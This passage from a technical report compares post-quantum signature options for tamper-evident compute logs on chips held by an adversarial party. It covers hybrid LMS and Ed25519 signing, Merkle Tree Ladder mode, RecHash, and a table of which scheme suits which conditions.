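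Kao recommends ML-DSA-65 for individual records and SLH-DSA for small numbers of anchors, and does not test LMS or XMSS. Kao's security model assumes the signing key is in a trusted environment and excludes physical attacks, so it has little relevance to a chip whose holder is the adversary. Re-signing or anchoring old records also preserves only what is in the log on that day, so if the holder has already deleted a week of records, the new signature covers the log without them.

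Signing every checkpoint with both LMS and Ed25519, and having the verifier require both signatures, could solve the problem of index reuse, which is specific to LMS. If a rollback makes the chip reuse an LMS index, the chip's holder may be able to forge a third LMS signature but cannot produce the matching Ed25519 signature without stealing the key. The second signature adds 64 bytes per checkpoint and protects against forgery until quantum computers can break Ed25519. Checkpoints that witnesses have recorded with both signatures by then stay protected.

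Ericsson advises NIST to discourage combined signatures in general. Where they are necessary, Ericsson prefers two independent signatures with separate keys over a merged format, and this would be easy to do for a log.

### Ladder mode and RecHash

Harvey, Kaliski and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Ladder (MTL) Mode Signatures*, describe a way to spread the cost of a large signature over many messages. The signer adds each message to a growing set of Merkle trees and occasionally signs a "ladder", the list of roots that together cover every message so far. The number of messages, written as a sum of powers of two, determines the sizes of the trees. A log of 5,088 entries has a ladder of six roots:

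5,088 = 4,096 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32.

To check an entry, the verifier needs the entry's path to one of these roots and a signed ladder that contains that root. The larger trees rarely change, so a path often still works with later ladders. A verifier with one recent ladder can check many entries without another signature.

A compute log with Merkle checkpoints already has most of this benefit, since one signature covers all the entries. Ladder mode would mainly provide a common format. It works with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and *Considerations for Integrating Merkle Tree Ladder (MTL) Mode Signatures into Applications* (Harvey, Kaliski and colleagues, 2026) notes that signing in batches can help a signer stay within a lower SLH-DSA limit. Ladder mode doesn't help a verifier who wants to check each message as it arrives, because every message would then need a newly signed ladder.

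The mode also brings back a counter, since the signer must never use a message index twice. Repeating an index produces two conflicting histories, but it does not reveal secrets as it does in LMS, because the indexes number messages rather than one-time keys. *Stateless Hash-Based Signatures in Merkle Tree Ladder Mode (SLH-DSA-MTL) for DNSSEC* (Fregly, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reports test versions for internet domain-name software. Ladder mode is not a standard, however. Harvey and colleagues published it as an individual draft, which expired in September 2026.

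RecHash, which Lizama-Pérez published in October 2026, signs an ordered series of records with hash chains and no tree. The signer reveals values from 64 chains for each record, and the next record uses earlier values from the same chains. In the main example, a set of chains covers 254 records, or about four hours at one record a minute, and the signer then uses it to sign the set that replaces it.

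RecHash assumes too much for a compute log because it requires an outside service that stores every accepted record in order and rejects rollbacks and competing versions. A verifier with such a service would already have solved the hardest problem in checking a log and could use a simpler signature. The revealed values also take 2,048 bytes per record, more than an LMS signature from a tree of height 25. Lizama-Pérez has not yet proved that the scheme resists quantum attackers or stays secure when one set of chains replaces another.

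### Conditions that favour each option

For a new chip that signs every minute, ML-DSA with daily keys is the easiest choice to defend, unless the verifier refuses to rely on lattices. LMS and HSS are attractive when the verifier wants security to depend only on a hash function and has good reason to trust the counter.

| Conditions | Preferable option |
|---|---|
| The chip can make only elliptic-curve signatures, will retire within a few years and reports to independent witnesses every day | Elliptic-curve signatures, with deposits that cover the signatures |
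| The log must stay credible for ten years, and the verifier accepts lattice assumptions but doubts the counter | ML-DSA |
| The same, and the log stays with the holder for long periods | ML-DSA with a new key every day |
| The verifier wants hash-only security and doubts the counter | SLH-DSA-128s, with a new key every day if outside copies are rare |
| The same, with hourly checkpoints and a need for shorter signatures | The smallest set in SP 800-230, once NIST approves it |
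| The verifier wants hash-only security, the signer has little computing power or storage, and independent experts have examined its counter | A single LMS tree, or XMSS with hourly checkpoints |
| The same, and old records must survive the theft of the chip's key | HSS with an outside root device |
| The designer has chosen LMS but still worries about rollback in the next few years | LMS and Ed25519 together |
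| The log already exists and has only elliptic-curve signatures | Merkle roots signed with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA before quantum computers arrive |
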